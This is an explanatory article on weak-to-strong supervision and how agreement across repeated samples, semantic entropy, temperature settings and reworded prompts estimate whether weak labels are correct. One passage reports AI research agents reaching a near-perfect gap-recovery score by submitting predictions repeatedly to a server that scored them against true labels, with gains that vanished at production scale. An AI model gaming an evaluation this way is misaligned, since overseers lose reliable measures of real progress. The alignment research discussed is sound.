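# Agreement across repeated samples and prompt variants as an estimate of weak-label reliability

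## Weak labels and the reason for asking twice

Weak labels are answers from a less capable model or a person (the weak supervisor) that developers use, unchecked, to train a more capable model (the strong student). To estimate whether a label is correct when nobody has the true answer, developers ask the supervisor the same question several times, in the same words or different ones, and trust the label more if the answers agree.

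The problem belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Companies train chat assistants partly by having people compare a model's responses and reinforcing the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. It may fail when a model produces, for example, a million lines of complicated code that no reviewer can follow. The reviewer is then a weak supervisor, and some of the judgments used in training are wrong.

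### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a way to study this situation before superhuman models existed. They used a small model in place of the human.

1. Make a weak supervisor. The researchers take a small pretrained language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on questions with true answers.
2. Label new questions. The supervisor answers questions from outside its training set, and its answers become the weak labels.
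3. Train a strong student. A much larger pretrained model learns from the weak labels and never sees the true ones.

For comparison the researchers also train the large model on true labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, stands for what the large model could do with perfect supervision. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

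Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 80% and the student 72%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is 20 points, and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

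In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying pictures, with an accuracy of 56.6%. A stronger vision model reached 74.9% with true labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, for a PGR of 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. A smaller student reached 63.7% with true labels and 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was higher, about 0.58, even though it was less accurate. PGR compares each student with its own accuracy on true labels, so it cannot be used to rank students by accuracy.

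The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the PGR was usually around 10%.

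Later methods have gone much further on some tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23, while nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude reached 0.97 within five days. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR, and computing a PGR requires true labels. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

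### What wrong labels do to the student

A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it much of the relevant knowledge, so the weak labels mainly have to show it which task to perform. But training also rewards the student for reproducing the labels, including their mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found clear signs of such copying. The students often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, so some of that agreement must have been on errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true answers often rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires true labels.

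The kind of error matters as well as the number. In one experiment on science questions, the same team built supervisors from a subset of the students' own internal features, so that the students could reproduce all of the supervisors' mistakes. The students barely improved on these supervisors. When the team instead used true labels with enough flipped at random to match the supervisors' error rate, the students became far more accurate than their labels. Random flips follow no pattern, so they average out over enough examples, whereas a student can learn a systematic mistake as if it were part of the task.

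In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out a version of this mathematically for students that are linear functions of fixed features, trained on squared error. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

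It is unclear how far the results with small models carry over to human supervisors. In the GPT-4 experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this result may be too optimistic, since future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and may easily imitate human mistakes.

Knowing which weak labels are correct can make them much more useful for training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) treats weak-to-strong training mainly as a problem of selecting data. In one of its tests, the weak supervisor answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A larger student scored 73.8% with no extra training and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels. When it trained on labels that a learned filter had selected as probably correct, it scored 80.9%, close to the 81.2%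 it reached with true labels.

That filter was trained on questions with known answers from a different test. In the situation the experiments are meant to imitate, even such questions may be unavailable. An expert, if one exists, could check a small sample of weak labels by hand to estimate the supervisor's overall accuracy, but this would not identify which of the other labels are wrong.

### Three ways of asking again

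The simplest way to collect weak labels is to ask each question once. In the chess experiments, Burns and colleagues took a single move per puzzle from the supervisor. A single move doesn't show whether the supervisor would have produced it on every attempt or was choosing among four moves with almost equal probability.

Behind the single answer lies an answer distribution, the probabilities with which a supervisor gives each possible answer to one question under a fixed way of asking. Repetition makes this distribution visible, and there are three common ways to repeat:

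- sampling, in which the developer sends the identical prompt several times and the randomness in text generation produces different answers;
- rewording, in which the question changes its phrasing but keeps its meaning;
- reordering, in which the options of a multiple-choice question, or the worked examples placed before it, appear in a new order.

Rewording a question or reordering its options can expose a weakness that repeated sampling misses. For example, a model that favors the first option may give the same answer in every sample but change it when the options are reordered. Guo and Yang (2024) applied both rewording and reordering to weak supervisors in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*.

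### Temperature

Sampling depends on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. As *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) sets out, the temperature T divides the logits before this conversion:

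probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. The effect is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1, which is the form in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025). For a question with three one-token answers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
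| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The same model gives answer A in 78% of samples at one temperature and 47% at another, so a level of agreement means little unless the temperature is known. The order of the answers stays the same in every row above zero, so for one-token answers, changing the temperature cannot replace a wrong top answer with the right one. Longer answers are less predictable, because the temperature acts on each token separately and the effects combine. However, *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that temperature affected the accuracy and variety of individual responses but rarely changed the answer that won the vote. Using one temperature for all samples remains standard practice. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) examines tasks where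 one success in several attempts is enough, and finds that mixing temperatures usually brings only a modest gain over a single well-tuned one.

At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should yield the same text every time, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. The 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The paper traces the variation to rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects the last digits of the sum. Rounding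 differences like these can't replace samples from the answer distribution.

Developers cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Rewording and reordering are still possible with such a model because they change only the prompt.

### Ranking and calibration

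The score that repeated answers give each label can be good in two separate ways. The first is that it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

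A score can also be calibrated, which means that its values hold as probabilities: among labels with a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the labels into bins by score, takes the difference between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, with larger bins counting for more:

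ECE = Σ (labels in bin / all labels) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

A score can have a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. If five right labels score 0.99 and five wrong ones score 0.95, the AUROC is 1 because every right label outranks every wrong one. But the average score is 0.97 and only half the labels are right, so the ECE with all ten in one bin is 0.47. If seven of ten labels are right and all ten score 0.7, the ECE is 0, but the AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right labels from wrong ones.

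A good ranking is enough for a developer who wants to keep the better-scoring half of the labels, but a rule such as "train only on labels that are at least 90% likely to be right" requires calibration. Calibration can also matter for the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives bounds that tie the strong model's accuracy and calibration to those of the weak model.

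A developer can't tell from either measure what share of the selected labels will be correct. The learned filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues had almost the same AUROC, 0.84 and 0.83, on two collections of math problems with different supervisors, but 95% of the labels it kept were correct in one case and 69% in the other. That share also depends on how many labels were correct before filtering and how many the developer keeps.

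### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, a distinction that the word "agreement" often blurs. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable, because a person who weighs 70 kilograms sees 72 every time. A scale whose readings scatter between 69 and 71 for the same person is less reliable, but the average of many readings is close to the true weight.

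Papers on weak supervision often call a label "reliable" when they mean that it is probably correct. This can mislead readers, because in measurement terms correctness is a matter of validity.

A weak supervisor can be inconsistent or consistently wrong. If a small model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in eleven samples and Sydney in nine, the developer can tell from the split that at least nine of the answers are wrong. If it names Sydney in all twenty, the label is false, but no disagreement reveals the error. A developer can't distinguish such a stable error, a wrong answer that the supervisor repeats across samples or prompt variants, from knowledge by looking at the answers alone.

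Adding more supervisors does not remove the difficulty if they share a mistake. Li and Cai show this for numerical answers. If the truth shifts by some amount and every supervisor's error shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, the answers stay the same. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the two situations apart, just as a reading of 72 could come from a heavier person on an accurate scale or a lighter person on a scale that reads too high.

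Some stable errors harm a student more than others. A supervisor may repeat a wrong answer to one question without making similar mistakes elsewhere, and such isolated mistakes can average out in training much as random flips do. Stable errors that follow a pattern across questions are more dangerous, because repetition doesn't expose them and the student can learn them. The value of agreement therefore depends on how many of the supervisor's errors change when it is asked again, which varies with the model and the task. The central question is how much one can infer about a label's validity from the supervisor's reliability.

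## Turning repeated answers into an agreement score

Repeated answers are easiest to compare when they have a fixed form, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option, because a program can count how often each one occurs. Free-text answers need an extra step because a supervisor can express the same answer in many ways.

### Self-consistency

The usual method for answers of a fixed form is self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022). The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

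1. Write the prompt. The developer places a few worked examples before the question, each ending with a phrase such as "The answer is 5."
2. Sample. The model writes K responses at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Extract. A program takes the final answer from each response, for instance the first number after "The answer is", and ignores the reasoning.
4. Vote. The program counts the extracted answers and returns the most frequent one.

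One of the test questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model took the most probable token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

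Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to end in the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. Choosing the most common of 40 sampled answers to each question raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. With enough samples, the vote picks the correct answer only if the model gives it more often than any single wrong answer.

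The team also tried weighting each response by its probability under the model. When the probabilities were adjusted for length, the weighted vote was right on 74.1% of the questions, almost the same as the simple count, because the adjusted probabilities were too similar for the weights to matter much. Without the adjustment, accuracy was only 59.9%.

### Vote share and entropy

The same counts also yield a score. If nₐ of the K answers equal a, the estimated probability of a is p(a) = nₐ/K. Two common ways to summarize these probabilities are:

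vote share = the largest p(a)

entropy H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. Computed with the natural logarithm, it ranges from 0 nats when all answers agree to ln K nats when all K answers differ (2.30 nats for ten answers).

Suppose ten responses to the bike question give 25 six times, 40 three times and 45 once. The vote share is 0.6, and the entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

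Other splits of ten answers give these values:

| Split | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Vote share ignores how the losing votes are divided, while entropy depends on it, so the two scores can rank questions differently. The label from the 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 split is more reliable than either label from the 5, 5 split by vote share but less reliable by entropy, even though the leading answer has six times as many votes as any other. On questions with only two possible answers, the two scores always produce the same ranking.

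### Choosing a label and scoring it

Papers use "self-consistency" both for choosing the most frequent answer, which changes the label, and for measuring how frequent that answer is, to estimate how far to trust the label.

The accuracy gains on GSM8K came from choosing better answers. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of responses agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so a low share could flag an answer that may be wrong. A developer can use agreement for either purpose alone, for example by training on every majority answer regardless of its score, or by collecting one answer per question and dropping those with little support.

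The score must measure agreement with the label the developer uses. In the bike example, the majority answer, 25, has a vote share of 0.6. If the developer instead keeps the temperature 0 answer, 40, the score should be 0.3, because only three of the ten samples gave that answer.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) scores a fixed answer in this way. The model generates one response at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, and the score is the share of the 20 that mean the same as the first. This takes only 20 comparisons per question and doesn't require sorting the samples into groups. The paper treats the score as an estimate of the probability of the model's most likely answer, but this holds only when the temperature-0 response is also the most common one among the samples.

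Low entropy can be misleading when the label differs from the majority answer. If nine of ten samples give 25 and the label from temperature 0 is 40, the entropy is only 0.33, which suggests a trustworthy label even though nearly all the samples differ from it. A developer can avoid this by using the majority answer as the label or by checking that the chosen label matches it.

### Semantic entropy

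Counting identical strings is unreliable for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as two answers to a question about the capital of France. Measuring the overlap in words or letters is also unreliable. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer "KRAS G12C" in one sample and "KRAS G12D" in another. The answers differ by one letter, but only the first is correct.

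*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups, called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised the method. Both versions rely on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

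1. The supervisor generates M answers to the question.
2. The first answer starts a group.
3. A second language model compares each further answer with one member of every existing group. It judges whether the first answer entails the second, and then whether the second entails the first.
4. If both hold, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
5. A program computes the entropy over the finished groups.

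Testing entailment in both directions prevents a detailed answer from being grouped with a vaguer one. "It opened in Paris in 1998" entails "It opened in 1998", but not the reverse. The second model also needs the question as input, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it entails nothing.

Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model, a version of DeBERTa-large that classifies pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They labeled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the model judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this task in most of their tests, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

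The probability of each group can come from the supervisor's own token probabilities or from counting. In the likelihood-weighted version, the probability of group Cᵢ is

P(Cᵢ) = (sum of p(s) over sampled answers s in Cᵢ) / (sum of p(s) over all sampled answers)

Here p(s) is the probability of the answer's whole sequence of tokens, usually with an adjustment that keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The count-only version, also known as discrete semantic entropy, uses the number of answers nᵢ in the group:

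P(Cᵢ) = nᵢ / M

In both cases the semantic entropy is SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ).

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with three answers to the question about France:

| Answer | Probability | Group | Probability of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| London | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats, which suggests considerable doubt, but the entropy over the two meanings is only 0.33. If each wording appeared once in a sample of three, the count-only version would give the two meanings probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and an entropy of 0.64. As the number of samples grows, the sample proportions approach the true ones and the difference between the two versions shrinks.

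The count-only version also works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version that uses them. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) also found that the two versions gave very similar values on average, in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

Scores from the 2023 and 2024 papers are on different scales. The 2023 paper estimates semantic entropy by averaging −ln P(Cᵢ) over the groups, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 instead of 0.33.

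### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters from the open OPT family. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory, and about as many from CoQA, which come with a passage of text. The models generated ten answers per question. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, a fairly lenient test.

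With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It ranked answers better than the entropy of the wordings, the average word overlap between samples, and P(True), a method of asking the model whether its own answer is true. On TriviaQA, the samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

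The 2024 experiments covered six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each set and left out any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 judged whether an answer matched the reference. The averages over all 30 combinations were:

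| Method | Needs examples with true answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Yes, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | No | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | Yes, for training | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy outperformed two methods that used true answers, which matters for weak labels because such answers may not exist. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. An AUROC of 0.79 means that in about a fifth of all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the wrong one is rated at least as trustworthy. Some of these cases are stable errors, which the method cannot detect.

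### Temperature

Temperature changes the answer distribution, so it also changes the score. In the earlier example, three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.59 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.04 at 2. It approaches zero as the temperature falls toward zero and its maximum as the temperature rises without limit, as *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains for single tokens. For three answers, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

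Temperature can also distort the ranking of questions. At temperature 0.2, the leading answer in this example has a probability of 0.97, so ten samples will all agree about 73% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time at temperature 1. When all ten agree, the question gets the same score as one that the supervisor always answers the same way. At very high temperatures, answers vary even on questions that the supervisor would otherwise answer consistently.

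Several studies have found that low temperatures weaken the score. In one comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 at temperature 0.3, 0.68 at 0.7, 0.70 at 1 and 0.77 at 1.4. *HACK* (2025) reports that with Mistral models, more wrong answers looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that sampling-based scores are not expected to work at all when the temperature is very low.

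Kuhn and colleagues, however, found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for OPT on TriviaQA. They attributed this to a trade-off in which raising the temperature makes answers more varied but less accurate. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. The OPT models had no further training after pretraining. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on a single option. Such models may need a higher temperature before their samples vary at all.

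A developer without true answers cannot measure which temperature gives the best ranking of the labels. A common choice is to generate the label at one temperature and the samples for the score at another. Farquhar and colleagues generated the answer at temperature 0.1, to make it more likely to be the model's best, and sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They did not find the method very sensitive to the details of sampling.

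### Mistakes in grouping

If the grouping step separates answers that mean the same thing, the entropy is too high, and a developer may discard a good label. If it merges answers that contradict each other, the entropy is too low, and the developer may keep a bad one.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of the first mistake. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "in 1998" in some samples and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The algorithm put these in separate groups and classified the answer as unreliable, although the reference answer gave only the year. If one sample gives the year and two give the full date, the count-only entropy is 0.64, but it would be 0 if all three were grouped together. No general rule about entailment can settle whether the exact day matters, because that depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

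A more lenient rule can make the score depend on the order of the samples. In a test with short answers, the same researchers grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "in 1998" matches both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 5 March 1998", which contradict each other. The algorithm compares a new answer with only one member of each group, so all three answers end up together if "in 1998" comes first, but not if one of the exact dates comes first.

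Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how often common tools make such mistakes, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each test. One test paired a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris", with a much longer one, such as a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained to detect entailment gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. Another test changed only the key fact in a correct answer and used a sentence encoder to compare the two versions. A sentence encoder is a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. It gave the contradictory versions a similarity of 0.91.

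These figures look much worse than the accuracy of over 92% in the hand check by Kuhn and colleagues, but Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. Chat models do vary in this way, since they may answer the same question with a single word or a full sentence. A developer can reduce the problem by telling the supervisor to answer in as few words as possible.

Refusals need separate treatment because ten "unknown" replies from a supervisor agree perfectly but contain no usable label. In a test with GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained "unknown", "not available" or similar words.

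### Too few samples

Even with perfect grouping, a small sample tends to make the supervisor look more certain than it is, because rare meanings may not appear. If a supervisor chooses among ten meanings with equal probability, the true entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten samples will contain six or seven of them on average, which limits the estimate to about 1.9 nats.

The number of samples can greatly affect the measured entropy. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) asked GPT-4o for solutions to 175 programming problems and grouped programs that behaved the same way. The average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly.

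McCabe and colleagues adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. The number of species that appear only once indicates how many remain unseen. If f₁ groups contain a single answer and the total number of answers is n, the estimated coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n

This estimates how much of the answer distribution the sample has captured. The correction multiplies each group's share p by C, and then divides each term of the entropy by the estimated chance that a group of that size would show up in the sample at all:

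H = −Σ Cp ln(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)ⁿ)

In the bike example, the answers split 6, 3 and 1, so one group has a single answer. The coverage is therefore 0.9, and the correction raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

The formula is older. McCabe and colleagues improved the estimate of the number of unseen meanings by also using the strength of the entailment between answers. They tested five models on four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, their version had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For one model on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64 to 0.78.

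Underestimating entropy does less harm when a developer only wants to rank questions and uses the same number of samples for each, since all the scores are then too low. It matters more when the number of samples varies or the developer applies a fixed cutoff. Even so, the corrected entropy ranked right and wrong answers better than the uncorrected versions did, and the estimated number of meanings, used alone as a score, did better still. If the grouping step splits equivalent answers, it creates false single-answer groups that make the score too high, and the correction raises it further.

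### Long answers

Many weak labels are longer than a sentence, but some of these contain a long chain of reasoning that leads to only one result, as in a physics problem. One can then compare the results and ignore the rest, as self-consistency does. Müller and colleagues applied this to scientific questions whose responses averaged 2,403 tokens on the hardest set. They generated ten responses per prompt. For calculations, they used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each response, and the score was the share of responses with the same number. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately and counted how many responses concluded that it was correct.

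A biography or a summary is harder to score because it makes many claims, some true and some false. Two biographies that agree on nineteen facts and differ on one do not mean the same thing, so they would fall into separate groups. Regenerating each sentence does not help much, since the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their work.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored the claims one at a time:

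1. A language model splits the text into individual factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

The method was tested on biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 wrote, in which 45 of the 150 claims were false. It ranked true claims above false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely true. Most of its errors came from the second step, because some questions weren't about the claim's main point. For weak labels, such scores identify doubtful parts of an answer, but the developer still has to decide whether to remove those parts or discard the whole label.

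### Graded similarity

Grouping answers requires a yes-or-no decision on whether pairs such as "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" are equivalent. Later methods instead score how similar each pair of answers is. In a simple version, a program fills a matrix with the similarities, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for equivalent ones, and divides every entry by the number of answers. It then computes the matrix's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and takes their entropy, −Σ λ ln λ. If all the similarities are 0 or 1 and form clean groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers, and the entropy equals count-only semantic entropy. If the vaguer BSkyB answer has a similarity of 0.5 to the two precise ones, the entropy is 0.52, between the 0.64 for separate groups and the 0 for a single group.

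Kernel language entropy, a method from 2024, is a more elaborate version of this idea. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as building a network that links each pair of answers, weighted by whether entailment holds in both directions, one or neither. The method then computes the same kind of entropy from the network. In the ranking by McCabe and colleagues, it shared the top places with two estimates of the number of meanings, which are much easier to interpret.

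Graded similarity scores can count differences in wording as uncertainty, which semantic entropy was meant to prevent. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that two equivalent answers with different wording may still have a similarity below 1, which raises the measured uncertainty. It recommends grouping equivalent answers first and then measuring the distances between groups.

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison of answers limits these methods more than the formula that follows it. They trained an encoder specifically to recognize when two answers to a question state the same fact. Each training example consisted of three answers to one question, two correct and one wrong, and the training moved the correct answers closer together and the wrong one away from them. They then used the encoder in existing methods on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with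 questions about images. Each question had 20 samples. The average AUROC was:

| Method | Entailment model | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy (two variants) | 0.677 and 0.682 | 0.756 and 0.756 |

Both changes helped, and the better comparison helped more. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The lower figure is far below the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues had reported on the same dataset with other models. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy with the entailment model scored 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. A low AUROC can therefore result from a poor comparison of answers, so it does not by itself show that the supervisor's agreement is uninformative.

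Training the encoder required true answers, but only for a separate set of questions. The encoder learned to recognize whether answers state the same fact, not whether they are true, so ten copies of the same false answer still form one group and receive an entropy of zero.

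## Changing the prompt: paraphrases, option orders and example orders

A supervisor that repeats the same false answer in every sample may give a different one when the developer rewords the question. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes asking GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is about 17 years older, so the answer is yes. GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%, so repeated sampling would mostly have produced "No". Given four paraphrases of the question, it answered "Yes" to two and "No" to two. Each of these answers had a probability of at least 83%, so the uncertainty became visible only when the researchers compared wordings.

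Sampling one prompt shows how widely the answers spread under that wording, but not how much the answer distribution would change under another.

### Variance within and between prompts

A rule from statistics, the law of total variance, separates these two sources of disagreement. Suppose a developer asks a question in n wordings, and the supervisor gives a particular answer with probability pᵢ under wording i. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

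p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the total variance of a variable that equals 1 when the supervisor gives this answer and 0 otherwise. The first term on the right is the average variance within a prompt, which repeated sampling can measure. The second is the variance between prompts, which a developer who uses only one wording cannot measure.

Suppose a supervisor always gives the correct answer, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" but always answers "Asquith" to the paraphrase "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The answers to each wording are unanimous, so the variance within each is 0. The probability of a correct answer is 1 for the first wording and 0 for the second, with an average of 0.5, so the variance between wordings is (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25. Ten samples from either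 wording alone would have a vote share of 1.0 and an entropy of 0. Five samples from each would have a vote share of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats.

Other supervisors could give different results for the same pair of questions:

| Correct under wording 1 | Correct under wording 2 | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
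| 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The supervisors in the first two rows are equally uncertain overall, but repeatedly sampling a single prompt shows this only for the second. The last row may be a stable error, in which the supervisor gives the same wrong answer under both wordings, so neither resampling nor rewording the prompt produces disagreement.

When there are more than two possible answers, one can add up the terms for all of them. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, instead represent each answer as a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and add up the variance of those numbers. The total again splits into a within-prompt part, which they call aleatoric uncertainty, and a between-prompt part, which they call epistemic uncertainty. "Epistemic" normally refers to a lack of knowledge, but here it covers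 only ignorance that makes the answer depend on the wording, so a supervisor that is wrong in the same way under every wording has no epistemic uncertainty by this measure.

With few samples, some variance between prompts appears by chance. According to Cox and colleagues, if wording had no effect on a model's answers and the model gave six answers to each paraphrase, differences between prompts would still account for about 17% of the total variance. In their test with two paraphrases per trivia question, the share was 38% for the chat version of Llama 2, a small open model, and 34% for the version without chat training.

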